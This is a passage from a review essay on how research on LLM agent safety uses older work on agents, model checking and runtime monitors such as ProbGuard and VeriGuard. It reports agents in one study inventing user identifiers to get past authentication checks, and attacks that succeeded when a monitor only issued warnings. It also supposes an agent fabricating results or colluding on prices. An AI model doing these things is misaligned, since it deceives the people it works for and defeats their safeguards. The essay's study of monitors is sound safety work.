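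3. It writes a query in a probabilistic temporal logic that Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, asking how likely the robot is to avoid every unsafe state from now on. PRISM, a model checker whose 2011 version the paper cites, computes the answer.
4. If the answer is below a threshold, the system intervenes. With a threshold of 0.9 and a computed probability of 0.86, it adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

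Wang, Wei and colleagues build a countdown automaton for rules with deadlines, such as requiring a car to move within ten seconds of a light turning green. For this they cite Baier and Katoen's 2008 textbook on model checking. In total, they use five of their 11 older references. In household tests, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion.

The theorem that matters most to ProbGuard was published in 2020, just outside the date range. In it, Bazille and colleagues showed how many observations are enough to make a learned probability model accurate to a chosen margin. ProbGuard uses the result to decide when to stop collecting runs, and Jun Sun co-wrote both papers. The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, well below the number the theorem requires, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of the resulting models, though their warnings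 may still be useful.

The three system papers use seven of their 16 older references. They use four of the five on temporal logic and model checking but none of the seven on runtime verification, even though AgentSpec and ProbGuard are runtime monitors. ProbGuard describes two of the runtime verification papers in some detail and explains how it differs from them. The system papers may use more of the model checking work partly because it supplies finished tools and logics that a new system can adopt, while runtime verification mostly supplies a general design that engineers can follow without using anyone's algorithm.

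Other recent papers reuse tools from formal verification. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks whether an agent follows the European Union's data protection law. It translates the agent's messages and tool calls into a sequence of events, labelled with the type of data and the purpose of using it, and checks the sequence with existing temporal-logic tools. The paper states that the verification engine "is not new", and that its contribution is the translation, the part that LLM agents make difficult.

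*Agentproof* (2026) applies classic model checking to agents whose steps a developer has laid out in advance as a graph. It turns a safety rule into an automaton and searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. With the three-state login rule, a graph of 5,000 nodes gives at most 15,000 pairs. Dantas and colleagues report that the tool checks graphs of that size in under a second, and that 55% of the 18 workflows they examined broke a rule requiring human approval. The paper's references include Baier and Katoen's textbook and JavaMOP, a runtime verification tool for Java. The method does not help with an agent that plans as it goes.

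By contrast, *Lean4Agent* (2026) claims that no known framework formally models and verifies an agent's workflow and its actual runs in a unified way. The passage before this claim cites eight works, the oldest from 2022. The claim may be right for LLM agents, but readers who use "agent" in the older sense would want a comparison with the model checkers for BDI programs.

The review by Dantas and colleagues uses several older theorems, mostly to explain why verifying groups of agents is difficult. Checking an ATL property takes a manageable amount of time if every agent can see everything. If agents have only partial information but remember all they have seen, no algorithm can decide every case. The second case is the realistic one for LLM agents, which generally cannot see each other's internal reasoning. Dantas and colleagues rely on these theorems to argue that both studies of multi-agent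 verification in their collection, by merging the whole system into a single automaton, avoid the question of what a group of agents could achieve by cooperating.

### What verifying an agent program involves

In 2006 Bordini, Fisher, Visser and Wooldridge described how to translate programs in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, into forms that existing model checkers could read. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues later built a checker that runs the agent program itself and supports several BDI languages. Both methods can check properties of the agent's mental state. For example, an engineer might check that a delivery robot never intends to use a lift it believes to be broken. The checker tries every combination of information the robot could receive and inspects the robot's lists of beliefs and intentions at each step.

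The user of MCMAS describes each agent by its possible internal states, its actions, and the actions it may take in each state, and does not need a BDI program. MCMAS can then check what the agents know and what a group of them can bring about. It suits questions about several agents, such as whether two bidders in an auction could cooperate to cheat a third.

### Whether it transfers to LLM agents

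There are good reasons to doubt that this research applies to LLM agents. A language model has no list of beliefs or intentions for a checker to inspect. It may write "I intend to ask for approval first", but that sentence is only output and may not determine its next action. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because the model chooses from about 100,000 word fragments at each step, which gives 10¹⁵ possible outputs of only three fragments. ProbGuard avoids these problems by making no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. Its monitor also worked on self-driving software that contains no language model.

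*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks temporal-logic properties of multi-agent systems without relying on explicit beliefs. The agents in these systems are controlled by neural networks with memory. LLMs are still too large for this method, because exhaustive analysis of a neural network becomes much harder as the network grows.

Even when part of a system is opaque, engineers can verify the part that governs it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues took this approach to autonomous vehicles and satellites in a 2016 paper. A BDI agent made the important decisions, while conventional control software did the steering. They checked the agent's choices for every input it might receive from the rest of the system. They showed that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be wrong, but not that its beliefs are true.

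The same approach works for the login rule. Suppose a small program sits between a language model and the company's database and records whether the agent has logged in. Each action the model proposes is a login, a data read or something else, so with two login states there are six cases. The program has to block only one of them, a read before a login. Checking all six proves that no unauthenticated read gets through, whatever the model proposes and however it produced the proposal.

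According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentVerify takes a similar approach by placing the language model inside a finite-state machine, as a component that may return any output, and checking the machine. VeriGuard's formally verified policy function is another example, and neither method requires knowing what the model believes.

The VeriGuard experiments show one limit of the proof. No attacks succeeded when the system stopped suspicious tool calls, but 11.9% succeeded when it only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan. The proof doesn't cover how the model responds to a warning, so a verified component has to be able to block actions.

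A verified component is also limited by the information it receives. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the facts that the policy function uses, so even a correct function can base its decision on a wrong fact. The review describes a related failure in a study of customer-service agents. The safeguards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The main cause was that agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. This is a single study, but it shows why a program that enforces "log in before reading" also has to confirm that the login is genuine.

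The reply justifies borrowing the architecture more clearly than citing research on BDI agents. A program that only permits or blocks actions has no goals of its own, and ordinary model checking can verify it. Another field also has a similar architecture. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues described "shielding", in which a component derived from a temporal-logic rule corrects a learning agent's unsafe choices. ProbGuard cites that paper as work it extends.

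Agent-program verification would add more if the governing component had to choose between goals. In ProbGuard's kitchen example, the robot is cooking when someone asks it to fetch a package. ProbGuard can warn the language model but leaves the decision to the model. A BDI component could instead hold an intention to watch the stove, suspend the errand when time runs short, and drop the intention once the stove is off. Engineers could then check that no sequence of interruptions keeps the robot away from the stove for more than ten minutes, provided it can always get back in time.

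Groups of agents are the other case where the older research has more to offer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) says that model checking of multi-agent systems is well established, but reports finding no earlier work that connects it to LLM agents following a negotiation protocol. The paper cites the 2002 paper on ATL and standard textbooks, including Wooldridge's, but its software only checks messages against fixed rules as they arrive. It gives speed and practicality as its reasons for not doing full model checking. The software can catch a message that breaks the protocol, but it cannot show whether two agents could exploit a third while obeying every rule, which is the kind of question ATL was designed to express.

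## Classic agent texts cited only for a definition

Recent papers tend to cite the classic texts on agents when they explain what an agent is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* cites all eight of its older agent works in one paragraph on definitions, and Plaat and colleagues cite five of their six in a similar paragraph. These texts supply mostly ideas, whereas papers on verification cite older work partly for logics and tools they can run.

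A definition can still determine which systems a survey covers, which parts of an agent researchers examine, or what a benchmark measures. Whether citing a text for a definition is perfunctory therefore depends on how the paper then uses it.

### Seven texts and what else they argue

Seven texts appear repeatedly in definitions and short histories of agents, cited either directly or through later summaries. Each contains much more than the phrase later authors take from it.

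- Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey usually supplies the four properties of autonomy, social ability, reactivity and proactivity. It also criticises common logics of belief, which imply that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real system could work all of those out.
- Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?" (1996) supplies a definition of an agent as a system that senses and acts on its environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda. Its main aim is to separate agents from ordinary software. A payroll program has inputs and outputs but is not an agent, because what it prints does not normally affect what it reads later.
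- Russell and Norvig's textbook supplies the most familiar definition, in which an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The book goes on to argue that an agent should choose the action with the best expected result, according to a stated measure of performance.
- Wooldridge's textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2002), supplies general descriptions of agents and of systems that contain several. Much of it is about how programs with different interests can reach agreement by voting, auctions and negotiation. It also warns developers against using agents where ordinary software would do.
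- Rao and Georgeff's "BDI agents: from theory to practice" (1995) supplies the terms belief, desire and intention. The paper argues that a full logic of these states is too slow to run in real time, and offers a simplified program loop that had already worked in an air-traffic system at Sydney airport.
- Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) supplies the philosophy behind BDI agents. Bratman argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. It settles a question and rules out conflicting options, which spares a person with limited time from deliberating all over again.
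- Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) supplies the image of intelligence arising from many cooperating parts. Minsky's parts, which the book calls agents, are too simple to think, and much of the book is about how some of them control or suppress others.

### Deleting a citation along with what came from it

The test of a citation used here is to remove both the reference and whatever the authors took from the cited work, then check whether any later category, measurement, argument or conclusion in the paper would change. Removing only the reference would almost never change anything, because the sentence would still be there. The test covers only use that is visible in the paper. It cannot measure influence, since authors may have learned to think about agents from a textbook that they cite once.

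Besides the AI Agent Index, the test covers five general papers on LLM agents. They are not safety papers in the strict sense, but safety researchers can take a definition of an agent from papers like these.

- Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, surveyed the first wave of LLM agents.
- Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, surveyed the ways in which several LLM agents work together.
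- Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, proposed a distinction between single agents and coordinated groups.
- Renney, Nethercott and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems*, described common designs and tried them in three organisations.
- Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, defined a set of terms for comparing AI systems that carry out research.

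| Paper | Older work cited | Place in the paper | What the authors take | Use after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Wooldridge and Jennings | Introduction and background | Four properties of an agent | One argument about LLMs, but not the framework |
| Tran and colleagues | Minsky | Introduction | Inspiration for teams of agents | None in the framework |
| Sapkota and colleagues | Castelfranchi, Ferber, BDI systems | Introduction | History, and the idea of delegating goals | None in the traits that define an AI agent |
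| Renney and colleagues | Lesser and Corkill, Hewitt | Introduction | Origins of multi-agent systems | None |
| AI Agent Index | Eight works, including four of the seven classics | One paragraph on definitions | The range of existing definitions | None in the criteria for inclusion |
| Akhbari | Rao and Georgeff, Wooldridge's textbook | Appendix | Names and general shape of the components | The names and shape, but no theorem |

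### Four properties in a survey from 2023

The survey by Xi and colleagues makes the most use of a classic definition. They use the definition's four properties to describe an agent without settling whether it really has a mind. They then argue for each property in turn that an LLM can have it, which would make the LLM a suitable "brain" for an agent.

They define autonomy almost exactly as Wooldridge and Jennings did in 1995. Their evidence is that LLMs can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, adjust their output to new input, and come up with original ideas. Their main example is Auto-GPT, an early LLM agent that made and carried out its own plans once a user gave it a task and some tools. This evidence bears on control over actions, but none of it shows control over an internal state, which the 1995 definition also requires. Originality is not part of that definition.

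Reactivity causes more difficulty. Xi and colleagues point out that developers can extend an LLM's perception beyond text by adding images and sound, and can give it tools so that it does more than write. But they concede that an LLM agent has to produce text before it can act, which slows its response. They play this down by comparing it to how humans think before acting.

That concession could have led to a measurement. Suppose a web page changes at random, on average once a minute, and an agent takes 20 seconds to choose an action. The chance that the page changes before the agent acts is 1 − e^(−20/60), or about 28%. The chance is about 0.2% for a simple program that responds in a tenth of a second. A safety benchmark could change a file or a price while the agent is deciding and record how often it acts on outdated information.

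For proactivity, Xi and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs form internal representations of goals and intentions, and evidence that LLMs can break a task into parts and revise a plan. But planning well in response to a user's request is different from taking the initiative. Wooldridge's textbook treats balancing the pursuit of a goal with reacting to events as one of the hard problems in building agents. Xi and colleagues don't address this problem because they discuss reactivity and proactivity separately.

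Xi and colleagues change social ability more than any other property in the 1995 definition. They replace the definition's agent-communication language with ordinary language and count this as an advantage, because people can read what the agents write to each other. They do not discuss the ambiguity that the formal languages were meant to prevent.

This one argument therefore depends on the four properties, and without them Xi and colleagues would need another reason to think that LLMs suit agents. The argument is weak. Wooldridge and Jennings chose an undemanding definition, which their "softbot" example already met, so meeting it cannot show that LLMs are better suited to the role than the technology of 1995.

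The four properties have much less effect on the rest of the survey. Its framework divides an agent into perception, brain and action, a division that comes from the definition based on sensors and actuators. When someone asks whether it will rain, for instance, the perception module converts the question into a form the model can use, the brain consults the weather and the forecast, and the action module answers and hands over an umbrella. The survey could drop the four properties and still keep all three modules, as well as its division of applications into single agents, groups of agents, and agents working with people.

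The survey proposes evaluating agents on four dimensions: utility, sociability, values, and the ability to keep evolving. Sociability resembles social ability, but autonomy, reactivity and proactivity have no matching dimension, so a reader could not use the four dimensions to check whether a system has all the properties that supposedly make it an agent.

### Older ideas that the other papers leave behind

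Tran and colleagues cite Minsky's book as an example of the human collective intelligence that inspired multi-agent systems, which is odd because the book is about the parts of a single mind. The categories in their own framework don't depend on Minsky. They describe an agent by its model, objective, environment, input and output, and collaboration by which agents take part, whether they cooperate or compete, how they are connected, and how they decide what to do.

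The survey reports that debates between LLM agents can be long and expensive, and that some conversations never end. The book could have helped with this, because Minsky suggested that when parts of the mind remain in conflict, the part in charge of them loses influence and a rival takes over. A designer could copy this by giving the task to a different agent after three rounds without agreement. An experiment could compare that rule with letting the debate continue.

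Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, is a harder case for the deletion test. Tran and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on it next to Minsky's book. They return to the idea later, when they describe agents that predict what their partners will do, but there they cite recent papers on LLMs. Removing the 2005 reference would therefore change nothing, even though the paper would be incomplete without the idea.

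Sapkota and colleagues summarise Cristiano Castelfranchi's work on social action and Jacques Ferber's on multi-agent systems, and make the stronger claim that their paper "builds on these insights". But they then define an AI agent by autonomy, specialisation in a task, and reactivity with some adaptation, leaving out social action.

One idea they mention would suit their second category, "agentic AI", in which several agents divide up a goal. Castelfranchi distinguished delegation, where one agent relies on another to do something, from adoption, where the other agent takes on the goal. Suppose a manager agent asks a research agent for three suppliers and only two exist. A research agent that has adopted the goal of finding real suppliers has a reason to report the shortfall, while one that only has to return three names may invent one. A test of the handover would need to check both what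 the manager asked for and what the research agent was trying to do.

Renney and colleagues trace multi-agent systems back to papers by Carl Hewitt in 1977 and by Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill in 1979. Counted by the same rules as other reference lists, 16 of their 98 references are older works. Five of those concern agents, and none of the five is among the seven classics. They cover the history in a few sentences and take their working definition of an agent from ReAct, the 2022 method in which an LLM alternates between reasoning and using tools. Under that definition, an agent consists of tools, a reasoning engine, memory, and software to coordinate them.

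Renney and colleagues warn that one agent's mistake can spread through the whole system, and users' ratings in two of the three pilots left room for improvement in reliability and correctness. Lesser and Corkill's research is directly relevant to this weakness. They studied networks of programs that worked with incomplete and partly wrong data and exchanged tentative results to correct one another. Renney and colleagues list a closely related design choice, whether an agent passes on its full reasoning or only its final answer. The older work gives a reason to pass on more than the answer, because the next agent cannot easily catch a mistake in steps it doesn't receive.

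Researchers can also repeat background statements without returning to the original work. Renney and colleagues say multi-agent systems are efficient because they divide labour, citing a 2015 paper on reaching average consensus in control systems. Tran and colleagues use almost the same sentence without a reference.

### Definitions written for safety and governance

In a governance document, a definition can determine which systems the document covers. Staufer and colleagues used their four criteria to help choose which products to include in the AI Agent Index. Those criteria therefore matter, but the eight classic citations fail the deletion test.

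Franklin and Graesser's payroll example could have provided a simple yes-or-no criterion, namely whether a program's output affects its later input. A program that e-mails a daily weather report is not an agent by their standard, because its e-mails don't affect the weather data it reads the next day. A coding agent qualifies, because its edits change the test results it sees next. The Index's criterion of environmental interaction is similar but leaves more to the reader's judgement.

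Two influential papers from 2023 define agents for similar purposes, and both treat agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al.) names four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit et al.) bases its definition on how well a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited supervision. The deletion test above does not cover these two papers, but their definitions can be compared with the 1995 properties.

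| Property in 1995 | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy |
| Reactivity | No close match | Adaptability | Environmental interaction |
| Proactivity | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
| Social ability | No match | No match | No match |
| Not in the 1995 list | Underspecification | Environmental complexity | Generality |

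"Underspecification" here means that a system can reach a goal without being told how, and "directness of impact" means that it affects the world with no person in between. The newer terms match the older list only loosely, and the matches do not show that anyone took them from it. Two groups thinking carefully about software that acts by itself may well arrive at the ideas of independence and goals separately.

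Like the Index, both 2023 papers leave out social ability. The omission is reasonable for a general definition, because a single agent can do serious harm without interacting with others. But a system can score the same on all the criteria whether it works alone or exchanges messages with a thousand other agents. Someone who used the definitions to decide which systems need the closest attention would have to consider interaction between agents separately.

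The newer definitions also conflict with one another. Sapkota and colleagues make narrow specialisation a defining trait of an AI agent, while generality is a criterion for the Index. A program that only filters e-mail, which they give as an example of an agent, would probably not qualify for the Index. Combining the findings of both would therefore mix results about different kinds of software.

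### Keeping the labels without the theorems

Akhbari openly defends taking only labels from the classics. The paper's vocabulary has eight parts: the agents, the available operations, how agents communicate, which agent may use which operation, what information agents share, how the system chooses its next step, how a run begins, and how it is scored. In an appendix, Akhbari traces the scheme's general form to classical multi-agent research, and explains that the older abstractions are useful for naming components and that the paper does not use them for the soundness theorems they were designed to support.

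Akhbari gives two reasons. First, classical theories describe an agent's internal state as beliefs, desires and intentions that follow rules of inference, but an LLM agent has a fixed language model and a context that nobody can read in those terms. Second, researchers can measure only how an LLM agent behaves over many runs.

This is a good defence where a theorem depends on beliefs. Rao and Georgeff's logic can require that an agent never intends something it believes to be impossible, and the designer of a BDI program can check this by comparing the program's list of beliefs with its list of intentions. With an LLM agent, a researcher can only watch for signs of a violation. If 1,000 independent runs showed none, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.38%, using the same 95% interval as for small samples of papers.

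However, some properties of an LLM agent do not depend on what it believes, and Akhbari's own notation is precise enough to prove them. One of the paper's examples is Glia, a system in which a Researcher agent writes and runs code while a Supervisor agent only comments. In this notation, the Supervisor's set of permitted operations is empty. An agent can perform only the operations in its permitted set, and nothing in Glia changes that set during a run. The Supervisor therefore never edits a file, whatever the language model writes, as long as the software enforces the permissions.

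The proof does not rule out indirect influence, because the Supervisor can still send a message that persuades the Researcher to make a harmful edit. Ruling that out would require limits on the Researcher as well. But the proof does show that formal reasoning about permissions and messages is still possible after discarding the theorems about belief.

Using an old label can also hide a change in its meaning. Akhbari counts something as an agent only if it has a private memory that lasts from one turn to the next. A critic that is called afresh each time, without notes from earlier turns, is therefore a "module". Under this definition, AI Scientist-v2, which produces research papers through many separate calls to a language model, is a single agent. Wooldridge's textbook, which the appendix cites, allows purely reactive agents that ignore their history, such as a thermostat. A comparison of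 how many agents two systems have would therefore come out differently under the two definitions.

A citation's place in a paper is a poor guide to its importance. The older works on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, also appear only in the appendix. Yet much of Akhbari's analysis is about their central idea, the gap between a system's score and the true quality of its work.

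### The charge of "conceptual retrofitting"

Another defence is that using the old theory more fully would be a mistake. Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in *Agentic AI*, argue that LLM agents work on entirely different principles from BDI agents, so describing them in BDI terms obscures how they really work. They call this "conceptual retrofitting". Researchers in multi-agent systems also object to borrowed terms, but mostly because they want papers that borrow the terms to use the theory too.

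The conceptual part of the argument is somewhat persuasive. A BDI program consults its stored intentions when it acts, whereas an LLM agent produces its next step from the text in its context and, as Abou Ali and Dornaika point out, may keep nothing from one session to the next. Someone who reads that an LLM agent "intends" to finish a task may wrongly expect the software to maintain that commitment. Abou Ali and Dornaika draw a similar contrast for groups of agents. The contract net, where agents bid for tasks, has explicit rules that can be formally checked, while coordination through conversation between LLM agents is much harder to trace.

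Their evidence comes from a systematic review of work from January 2018 to March 2025. They searched six databases, using terms that included "BDI agent" as well as "LLM agent", and collected 165 records. Removing duplicates left 120, and screening left 78. They then added 12 theoretical papers on symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic to which BDI agents belong, for a total of 90. They sorted the studies into symbolic, neural and hybrid approaches and compared their applications and ethical problems.

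That design cannot show how common retrofitting is, because they never counted the papers that describe an LLM agent in BDI terms. They also didn't check whether any such description was wrong. They call retrofitting a problem "identified in prior reviews", but their table of six earlier surveys lists other weaknesses, such as missing benchmarks and a lack of technical detail.

There are also reasons to doubt how the review classifies the literature. Its table sorts 90 entries into neural (49), hybrid (37) and "symbolic / hybrid" (4), with no purely symbolic category. The last four are the healthcare studies, the main support for the review's claim that symbolic systems dominate healthcare. Yet all four titles mention LLMs or LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications. If those systems do run on LLMs, Abou Ali and Dornaika have themselves applied a symbolic label to neural software.

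The table also omits both works they name as examples of the 12 added papers, although its entries still total 90. Only 12 of their 176 references date from 2019 or earlier, and at most five of those are about symbolic AI as they define it, so most of the 12 added "seminal" papers must be recent or missing from the reference list. They cite a 2024 paper for the BDI model and do not cite Rao and Georgeff, Bratman or Wooldridge. Their charge that others misapply a theory would be more convincing if they described the theory from its original sources.

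The boundary between the two traditions is also not clear enough to support the charge. Abou Ali and Dornaika classify Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty, as symbolic and deep reinforcement learning as neural, although researchers usually formulate deep reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes. They call the mechanisms of the two traditions "fundamentally incompatible" and then recommend building systems that combine them. Their references already include a 2025 paper that integrates BDI agents with LLMs for work with robots, but they cite it only for a point about computing costs.

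Whether a BDI description fits may depend on the system and the description's purpose. Xi and colleagues report that researchers have long disagreed about attributing intentions to machines. Some regard it as unscientific, while others find that it can explain and predict behaviour well without any claim about the mechanism. On the second view, calling an LLM agent's goal an intention is wrong only if it leads to bad predictions.

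An experiment could test this for a particular agent. Many LLM agents keep a written to-do list, which looks like a list of intentions. A researcher could run the same task 100 times with an item on the list and 100 times with only that item removed. If the agent carried out the step in 90 runs with the item and 10 without it, the list would be guiding its actions much as an intention should. If the figures were 90 and 88, the item would be making little difference. In further runs, the researcher could leave the item in place but remove the reason for it, for example by cancelling the meeting the agent was preparing for. Bratman's account and the BDI programs based on it both imply that the agent should then drop the step.

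## Whether LLM agent systems use older ideas without citing them

A reference list does not show what a system's designers knew. If a paper describes LLM agents that bid for tasks but does not cite Reid Smith's contract net, its designers may have picked up the idea from the older field, perhaps at second hand, without crediting it, or they may have thought of it themselves. The resemblance may also be superficial, and the system may lack the rules that made the contract net work. Unacknowledged borrowing is a failure to give credit and rediscovery wastes effort, but a missing rule can leave a fault that earlier research would have prevented.

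Comparing old and new work can show whether an older idea is missing from the new work. If the idea is present, it is much harder to tell whether it was borrowed or rediscovered, because engineers who face the same problem often reach the same solution. Shared arbitrary details are the best clue. Almost any message format will have a sender and a receiver, so finding both in a new format is weak evidence of borrowing. But the agent languages of the 1990s used the word "performative" for the label that marks a message as a request or a promise. Few people would choose that word by chance, so finding it in a new format would suggest borrowing.

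Two studies compare the content of older and newer research on a larger scale. La Malfa and colleagues looked for features of older multi-agent research that papers on groups of LLM agents lack. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) looked for newer mechanisms that match older ones. Neither study focuses on safety, so their results apply to safety papers only indirectly.

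### What papers on groups of LLM agents leave out

La Malfa and colleagues published their complaint about borrowed vocabulary in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, so they addressed the community they were criticising. They base part of their case on three counts.

| Subject | Papers examined | Where the papers came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 112 | The "Benchmark & Evaluation" section of a public list | Mostly partially observable, deterministic and discrete, and nearly all text |
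| Asynchronous interaction | Not stated | Academic papers, industry reports and white papers | 22 works model or discuss it |
| Emergent behaviour | More than 60 | Google Scholar, Scopus and another public list | Only a few define a clear metric |

The first count classifies agents' surroundings using a scheme from the older field. An environment is partially observable if each agent sees only part of it, deterministic if the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and discrete if it changes in separate steps. La Malfa and colleagues did not classify any environments from before LLMs, so their count cannot show a break with earlier practice. Tileworld, a well-known test environment from 1990, was also a grid on which agents moved in discrete steps.

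The reliance on text is a clearer difference. If a designer publishes a list of permitted actions and their effects, any program can take part, even a ten-line script, but when the environment consists of conversation in English, only participants that can follow the conversation can take part.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that no environment containing LLMs can be fully deterministic, because a model may answer the same prompt differently. This confuses the agent with its environment. A chessboard is deterministic even if one player chooses moves by rolling dice. The other player cannot predict those moves, but cannot predict a human opponent's either. Safety guarantees like the one in the login example depend on this distinction between agent and environment.

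The second count is about agents that act without waiting for a turn. Suppose an account holds $100 and two purchasing agents each want to spend $80. Each agent checks the balance and then pays. These four steps can happen in six orders, and in four of them both agents check before either pays, so both payments go ahead. A central program that lets one agent finish before the other starts produces only the two safe orders, so tests run that way would never reveal the fault. The standard remedy, which came from research on concurrent programs decades ago, is to lock the account from the check until the payment is complete.

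To show that 22 is a small number, La Malfa and colleagues mention a public list of more than 1,400 papers on multi-agent LLM systems. Dividing 22 by 1,400 gives 1.6%, but this is not a measured rate, because they do not say that they searched the whole list. A paper may also run its agents asynchronously without discussing it. On the other hand, they used a loose standard for what to include. The 22 include a 2023 method in which several models debate a question in rounds, each reading the others' previous answers before replying, which is close to taking turns.

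One of Fan and Lan's examples shows how people can use an older idea without citing it. They criticise AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building groups of LLM agents, because developers have to arrange asynchronous calls for each action themselves. The version they inspected passes messages between "actors", separate programs that communicate only by message and handle each message when they are ready. Carl Hewitt and colleagues proposed this design in 1973. Anyone who builds on AutoGen now uses this design, but few would think to cite Hewitt.

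La Malfa and colleagues' third criticism, that few papers measure emergent behaviour, is the hardest to check. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a group shows but its members do not show alone. La Malfa and colleagues don't give an exact number for "few", and the first version of their paper names the places they searched but not the papers they found. The criticism is still reasonable. To test whether two pricing agents collude, a researcher could record what each charges against a simple competitor with fixed rules, and then what they charge against each other. A rise from $10 to $14 would be a measurement of emergent behaviour, unlike a transcript in which the agents sound cooperative.

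Failures in published systems are better evidence that something is missing. In CAMEL, two LLMs work on a task by sending each other messages. Its designers saw the models swap roles, repeat instructions and get stuck in endless exchanges. La Malfa and colleagues attribute these failures to the reliance on free text. A contract-net conversation with one bidder has at most four messages: an announcement, a bid or refusal, an acceptance or rejection, and a report of the result. A program that enforces this order rules out endless exchanges and swapped roles. It would not stop an agent from bidding for work that it cannot do. This resembles a failure La Malfa and colleagues describe in another system, where the models hallucinated abilities they did not have.

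The first version of their own paper misdescribes a classic that it cites, although the mistake does not undermine their recommendations. For their account of communication they cite J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), one of the sources of the speech acts in agent languages. They describe an illocutionary act as one with no intended effect on the hearer, and give a warning as an example of a perlocutionary act. For Austin, stating, warning and requesting are all illocutionary acts, because each is something a speaker does in saying the words. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as alarming the hearer.

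La Malfa and colleagues' one direct claim about citation is that large companies' agent frameworks draw on "(and only cite)" machine learning research. They support this with links to documents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they don't count citations. Engineering guides often have no reference list, so a missing citation there means less than in a research paper.

They also give several arguments against their own position. A central program and a fixed workflow may be enough to coordinate LLM agents, and companies that build such systems recommend simple designs. Most practical tasks may not need an open environment that any program can join. Natural language may be good enough for communication, especially as its cost falls. One method they cite cuts the text that models process by 28% to 73%, but it needs expensive tuning that does not carry over to other tasks. Biologists and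 economists also often study emergent behaviour by observing it.

The argument for central control is strong. In the purchasing example, running the agents one after the other removes the fault completely, though it makes the system slower. A designer who does this doesn't need research on asynchronous agents and can reasonably leave it out of the references. The argument fails once agents belong to different owners, because no single program can decide which agent goes first.

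### Testimony from the older field

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Vicent Botti, a researcher on multi-agent systems, gives examples of "agentic AI" that resemble older research. IBM illustrates the term with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances, which Botti points out is simply a multi-agent system. In another example, an LLM "planner" creates "executor" agents for parts of a task and collects their reports, much like the hierarchies in older research.

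Both comparisons are fair, but they show only that the old and new designs are similar. Dividing a job among subordinates is such an obvious idea that many people could have had it independently.

Botti's history of standards is a better example of a recurring problem. In the 1990s, researchers found that agents from different developers could not work together without common interfaces, and the standards body FIPA began its work in 1996. Developers ran into the same problem when toolkits for LLM agents multiplied in 2024 and 2025. One response is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI assistants to connect to outside systems. Botti welcomes the protocol but offers no evidence about whether its designers had studied FIPA's experience.

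Botti also grants that LLMs add an important ability to interpret an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps, whereas a conventional BDI program can use only the plans in its library. Botti recommends keeping the established terms and reusing the established results. Using the old terms would make the older literature easier to find, but the examples do not show how much of it would help.

Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum make a broader claim in *Agentifying Agentic AI*. In a table, they list ten concepts from older agent research and rate how far agentic AI uses each one. They mark six with a cross, including BDI designs, negotiation, norms, trust and voting. They give the other four, including communication protocols and joint planning, a warning sign for weak or informal use. These ratings are their expert opinion, as they did not examine a sample of systems.

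Some of the crosses are too sweeping. They mark voting and other methods of group decision as "not used", but La Malfa and colleagues complain that several multi-agent LLM systems amount to little more than majority voting. Those systems use an old idea, whether or not they cite it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Five copies of one model are likely to share many errors, so designers should expect a smaller gain than they would get if the errors were independent.

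The Dignums are more convincing when they describe a specific failure. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor to the university and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The user wants an answer only if the host's agent already has the arrival time. If the host's agent is an LLM, it might go further and ask the visitor, explaining who wants to know. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me". A designer could add this distinction to an LLM agent without adopting any theory of mental states.

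They also acknowledge that the agents community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". This suggests that carelessness by newcomers may not be the only reason for missing citations. They propose starting with a traditional agent and letting an LLM handle particular parts, such as the practical details of a complex action, while the agent checks the result. They illustrate the idea with travel bookings and deliveries but report no experiment comparing it with an ordinary LLM agent.

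### Nineteen matches between old and new designs

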